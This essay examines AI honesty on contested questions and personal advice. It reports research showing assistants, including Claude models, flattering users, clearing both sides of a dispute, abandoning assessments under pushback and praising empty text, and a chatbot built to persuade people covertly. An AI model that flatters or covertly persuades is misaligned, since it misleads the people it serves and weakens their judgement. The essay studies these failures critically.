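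An assistant should divide a contested question into parts before deciding which parts need a balanced answer. If a user says studies prove that the death penalty deters crime, or that it doesn't, the assistant should correct them, because the research supports neither claim. It should not give equal weight to both sides on whether courts have imposed wrongful death sentences, because they certainly have. On whether any murderer deserves to die, it should be able to state both positions in terms their defenders would accept. A better evaluation would score these parts separately. It could also borrow the method of the German and Dutch party test, which changed the evidence and checked whether the models' answers changed with it.

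### Can an assistant be neutral at all?

Jillian Fisher, Ruth Appel and colleagues argued in 2025 that true political neutrality in AI is impossible. Even a careful reply has to put something first, leave something out and choose particular words. "Capital punishment", "execution" and "state killing" can all refer to the same event, but supporters and opponents of the death penalty wouldn't use each term equally often.

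The midpoint also varies by country. About half of Americans support the death penalty, so a reply that gives each side equal space looks balanced in the United States. Every member of the European Union has abolished it, so a Danish reader might see the same reply as an attempt to reopen a settled question. An assistant could try to adjust its summary to the user's country, but then the fairness of a moral summary would depend on the user's location. Giving everyone the same summary would mean choosing a midpoint for the whole world. Metaethical views don't provide one either, since a realist may think one side is entirely right and a relativist may deny that a neutral standpoint exists.

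The argument refutes any promise of perfect neutrality, but it doesn't show that all answers are equally slanted. "State killing" is more loaded than "the death penalty", and a reply that mentions wrongful convictions but not the victims of murder is less balanced than one that mentions both. Fisher and colleagues accept this and suggest ways to approximate neutrality, such as presenting several reasonable perspectives, being open about bias, and ensuring that people can choose among systems with different leanings.

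For honesty, openness is the most promising of these suggestions because it doesn't require the assistant to find a midpoint. An assistant can tell the user that it has treated US opinion as its reference point, or that it has left out a position it considers marginal. Choice among systems will help less if the systems resemble each other, as the experiments on open-ended prompts suggest they often do.

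### How much could an assistant sway people?

The case for reticence is stronger if assistants can change many people's political views. They are persuasive in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments in which seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

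The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Even an assistant that never gives its own opinion may persuade users by offering an unbalanced set of facts, such as eight against the death penalty and two in favour.

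But participants in such experiments have a persuasive conversation because researchers assign them one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
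- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

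Usage data suggest that people seldom ask an assistant how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026) reported on a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 percent of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a broader category than the political questions counted in the public collections. About 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and only about 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000, included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Requests for an opinion on an issue such as the death penalty could be more common, since they needn't mention a vote.

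These results weaken the argument that an assistant must hide its views to protect elections, but they don't remove it. If 100 million voters were evenly split on a policy, and a widely used assistant consistently favoured one side and persuaded 1% of the other, 500,000 people would switch, enough to decide a close referendum. The experiment also covered only one economic policy over eight weeks, and people might be easier to persuade on a subject they know little about.

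The larger effect is more relevant to an assistant that gives its view on request, because such a conversation can turn into open persuasion. None of the three groups received the kind of answer that policy recommends, a short opinion with reasons and the best objection to it. The effect of such an answer could be well below 21 points, but nobody measured it in this experiment. Until someone does, an assistant that shares its view on the death penalty has good reason to be brief and not to press the point unless the user wants to argue.

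Changing someone's mind doesn't necessarily harm them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. A voter who drops the claim that each execution saves 18 lives after reading about the National Research Council's review has been persuaded and is better informed, but if they drop it because an assistant invented a contrary study, they have been manipulated. An attitude scale would record the same change in both cases, so researchers also need to check whether what the assistant said was true.

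## What is an honest answer to a request for personal advice?

People can read an expert committee's review of the research on whether the death penalty deters murder, but they will find no such review of their own quarrel at work. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I missed one deadline, and my boss gave my biggest client to a colleague in front of the whole team. Was he in the wrong?"

The assistant has heard only her side. It doesn't know whether the boss had warned her before, whether the client had asked for someone else, or what harm the delay caused. It also doesn't know what she wants. She might hope to win the client back, get an apology or find a reason to resign, and good advice for one of these aims could be bad advice for another.

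Here are three possible replies:

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Flattering | "You have every right to be furious. Humiliating you over one deadline was toxic, and you deserve a boss who values you." |
| Evasive | "Conflicts at work are complicated, and there are usually two sides. Only you can decide how you feel about what happened." |
| Honest | "From what you describe, he should have told you in private. I can't tell whether moving the client was unfair. I'm assuming he hadn't raised problems with your work before. If he had, or if the client had complained, he may have had good reason. If you want the client back, I'd ask him for a meeting and start with how you'll avoid missing another deadline. If you'd rather look for another job, you may not need that conversation. That's your choice." |

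When a user asks for advice about a boss who has just upset her, a flattering reply condemns the boss on her word alone. If the assistant doubts her account, it is saying something it doesn't believe, and if it has no doubts, it is far too confident, since it wasn't there.

A user learns nothing from an evasive reply and may even take it as support. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often interpreted "neutral" replies about their conduct as approval.

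In an honest reply, the assistant judges the part of the situation that depends least on the missing facts. Whatever the boss's reason for moving the client, he could probably have told her privately. On the decision to move the client, the assistant states its assumptions and what would change its mind, so she can correct it. It then says which goal its advice serves and leaves the choice of goal to her.

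Sometimes an assistant should ask a question before giving advice. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Baek, Lee and Shin, 2026) examined 16,447 requests for advice from public chat collections, on topics from laptops to personal problems. In the largest collection, about one request in six was long but contained little useful information. Models tended to answer these vaguely without asking for clarification, although they did ask when requests in a different style left out just as much. Length may make missing information harder to notice. For example, a user can write 400 words about how a meeting felt without mentioning what her boss said.

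### How often Claude flattered people who asked for guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports how one assistant handled requests like these. The company randomly sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier identified 37,657 of these as requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they themselves should do, as in "Should I take the job?" Our user's request might not have counted unless she had also asked what to do about her boss.

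Health and wellness made up 27 percent of the guidance conversations, careers 26 percent, relationships 12 percent and personal finance 11 percent. The rest concerned personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality. These are the shares in which Claude behaved sycophantically:

| Conversations | Sycophantic |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
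| User pushed back | 18% |
| User didn't push back | 9% |

Relationship conversations made up 12 percent of the total, and Claude was sycophantic in 25 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of all conversations. They therefore accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to. Anthropic chose to work on sycophancy in relationship conversations and didn't explain the higher rate in conversations about spirituality.

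The grader, an AI model called Claude Sonnet 4.5, looked at whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. A grader can apply these criteria without knowing who was right in a quarrel. Claude could speak frankly and still be wrong about the boss, so the 9 percent does not measure bad advice.

The gap between 18 and 9 percent also needs careful interpretation. People pushed back in 21 percent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent in other domains, and Anthropic thinks this pressure makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. That is plausible, but a model can fail to hold its position only if someone challenges it, so pushback gives it an extra way to fail. People may also push back more in disputes that are harder to judge.

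To train its next models, Anthropic identified the kinds of pushback that tended to produce flattery, such as criticism of Claude's first assessment or a lot of one-sided detail. It built artificial relationship scenarios around them. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution.

Anthropic then stress-tested Claude Opus 4.7 on real conversations that users had shared as feedback and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 received part of each conversation as though it had written the earlier replies, which makes it harder to change course because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. It was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it improved in other domains too. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy.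 An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the chat.

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much the new training data contributed, because many other things changed between the models. Its staff checked only a small subset of the grades by hand. Claude did the grading in both the training and the test, so any kind of flattery it doesn't recognize could have been missed in both. Since the test used only conversations in which earlier models had failed, it doesn't measure how often the new models flatter people in ordinary use.

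### Telling the same story from both sides

It is hard to tell flattery from sincere agreement in a single conversation. If an employee has asked about a dispute with her boss, a tester can learn more by also writing the boss's version: "Someone on my team missed a deadline, so I gave her biggest client to a colleague and announced it at our team meeting. Was I in the wrong?" If the assistant tells the employee that her boss was wrong and tells the boss that he wasn't, it is siding with whoever asks, and the tester can see this without knowing who was right.

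*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a large scale. It used 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were "the asshole". The forum had judged each of these posters not at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other party's point of view, and models had to say whether the narrator of each version was at fault, with no other answer allowed. On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48 percent of pairs. The rates ranged from 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 percent for a small Llama model.

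Those models are now old. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran the test on newer ones in the spring of 2026, using 1,000 pairs. They compared the consumer apps that most people use with the API, the programming interface through which developers and most researchers reach a model:

| Model | Cleared both sides, API | Cleared both sides, consumer app |
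|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

For three of the four, a researcher testing through the API would have found about half as much sycophancy as app users did. Companies add instructions and features to the apps, some meant to make conversations warmer, but Klem and Peters couldn't establish what caused the differences.

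A model may clear both sides without flattering either. It may judge that neither did anything wrong, which the two permitted answers don't let it express. The two versions may also contain different facts. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52 percent of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If the rewritten version of our story left out the team meeting, an honest assistant could reasonably clear the boss. When Wang kept only the faithful rewrites, the measured rate fell by 13 points, though it remained substantial. A better test would check that the facts match and let models answer "neither" or "it depends on whether he had warned her".

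*ELEPHANT* also measures three subtler habits, by comparing models' replies to general requests for advice with replies that people had written:

| Habit | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validating the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoiding direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the situation | 88% | 60% |

These figures are weaker evidence of dishonesty. Sympathy is often appropriate, and a grader could mistake a well-founded "it depends" for avoidance. GPT-4o did the grading here too. Cheng and colleagues found that it agreed well with human annotators, but in the later study by Klem and Peters it agreed poorly. There, GPT-4o labeled 53 percent of a sample of replies as accepting the user's framing, while two human annotators labeled 31 and 36 percent that way.

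Companies may be unintentionally training models to be validating and indirect. Developers train models on pairs of replies in which people have marked the one they prefer. Cheng and colleagues examined collections of these pairs and found that the preferred replies were more validating and less direct, by a few percentage points. The researchers also tried telling models to be less validating "when it is appropriate", but the models tended to apply the instruction everywhere or nowhere.

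A user can run a rough version of the two-sided test herself by opening a new chat, with memory turned off, and telling the story as her boss would. If the assistant supports him as warmly as it supported her, she shouldn't give much weight to either reply.

### What flattering advice does to people

In their separate study of users, published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with people. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51 percent of disputes where the Reddit forum had judged the poster in the wrong.

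The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own past with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. These are the effects of the sycophantic version relative to the critical one:

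| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like wording | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

Neither the wording nor the label significantly changed these effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had the critical version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had the sycophantic version.

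Nobody knows who was right in the participants' own conflicts, so some who grew more confident may have been right to. But the researchers assigned the models at random, so whether a participant got a response that supported their side didn't depend on the merits of the case. The response still changed how right they felt. The experiments had no neutral group, so they don't show how much of the gap came from praise rather than criticism. They also measured what people said they would do, not whether they later made peace.

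People seem to act on AI advice, at least by their own account. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the advice group said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5 percent of the control group, since the chatbot also gave some advice about hobbies. The rate was above 60 percent even when the stakes were high.

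People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, and a few weeks later there was no difference. Luettgau and colleagues found no link between the model's overall sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. When they broke sycophancy into parts, they found that people followed advice more often after more flattering conversations, but they hadn't deliberately varied the flattery, so it may not have been the cause. The trial covered one conversation per person with a 2024 model that had an extra filter for harmful advice.

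People who take advice may still judge the reasons given for it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI system had justified badly. This is another argument for giving our user the longer reply, because she can check its reasons against what she knows about her boss.

### Feedback on a poem or a plan

A user's own work raises a similar problem, because the author usually hopes for praise. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define excess praise as the amount by which a model's praise exceeds what the work deserves:

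excess praise = praise given − praise warranted, or zero if that is negative

Better work deserves more praise, but the same work deserves less when its author is expected to be more capable. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who solves a simple sum but not an engineer who does the same. By this measure, 15.1 percent of GPT-5.4's replies and 12.0 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's contained excessive praise. Claude's rate was 0.3 percent on chemistry questions and 1.3 percent on economics, but 41.9 percent on moral reasoning. When a teacher offered the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude praised its poetic quality.

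Models thus praised people most freely on questions with no checkable answer, though a long moral argument also offers more to praise than a chemistry answer. Whether praise is excessive is also a matter of judgement. Two experienced schoolteachers labelled replies as excessive or not, and they agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58) and somewhat less with the researchers (0.45).

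An assistant can reasonably adjust its praise to the author's ability, but it is more honest to say so, because the praise can otherwise mislead. A beginner who hears that her poem is "excellent" may send it to a magazine, when the assistant meant excellent for a beginner.

Research on writing feedback suggests that an honest answer should also include specific criticism alongside any praise. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) asks for comments that are specific to the story and identify its biggest problem, and rules out purely positive feedback while problems remain. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes a feedback tool designed to pair specific praise with criticism to avoid flattery. Writing professionals rated the tool's balance of praise and criticism higher than any of its other qualities.

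Suppose our poet wrote her poem for her father's memorial service and asks whether it is good. An assistant could reply:

> The line about his coat is the best one, because it shows he's gone without saying so. The main problem is the third stanza, where the metre breaks down for no clear reason. I think it's ready to read at the service. If you want to send it to a literary magazine, I'd rework that stanza first, though I'd still expect most magazines to turn it down.

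Kindness can justify changing this reply. If the service is tomorrow and she hasn't mentioned magazines, the assistant can leave out the last sentence, begin with its praise for the line about the coat, and describe the metre gently. But if she asks whether a magazine would take the poem, it shouldn't say yes to comfort her. She would learn the truth from the rejections, and would then have less reason to believe the praise.

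Inflated praise may not even be kind. Vennemeyer and colleagues review psychological research suggesting that praise helps when people think they have earned it. People praised for their effort or method tend to persist, while praise for being brilliant can make people's self-worth depend on success. An assistant also often lacks the evidence to call someone brilliant. Anthropic describes a user who wanted Claude to validate their writing and eventually asked it to estimate their intelligence from the text. Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, while the newer Mythos Preview said it didn't have enough information to judge.

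Plans are often easier to judge because users say what the plan must achieve. Suppose the woman who lost her client decides to resign tomorrow. She has savings for two months and has said that she can't miss a rent payment. An assistant that calls this brave may be right, but it should also tell her that she will probably miss a rent payment unless she finds work within two months. She can still decide that she would rather take that risk than see her boss again.

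### When the user wants support

Many people who describe a bad day at work don't want an assessment of it. A friend who answered the story about the client with a list of assumptions would seem cold, and someone who feels judged may stop talking before getting any help. On this view, the flattering reply is ordinary comfort, and an honesty norm that forbids it is too strict.

The norm lets the assistant choose what to say to comfort the user, as long as it believes what it says. It can tell her, "That sounds humiliating, and I can see why you're upset," without claiming that her boss acted unfairly. If she has said she only wants to vent, the assistant can stop there and keep its doubts about her story to itself. It would violate the norm if it called the boss toxic while thinking he may have had good reasons.

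An assistant can also mislead by withholding its opinion, since people tend to take neutral replies as approval. Suppose she goes on, "So I'm going to email the whole team about what he's really like." If the assistant answers only that her anger makes sense, she may reasonably conclude that it supports the email. The assistant could prevent this by adding, "I'd wait before sending that, because I think it could hurt you more than it hurts him."

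A user can also ask for one-sided encouragement, such as a pep talk before a job interview. This deceives nobody, because both sides understand its purpose. Flattery the user hasn't asked for can deceive, even if the user likes it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again, but they also often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They hadn't agreed to a pep talk, and many seem to have thought they were getting an independent opinion. If an assistant can't tell whether a user wants encouragement or an independent opinion, it can ask.
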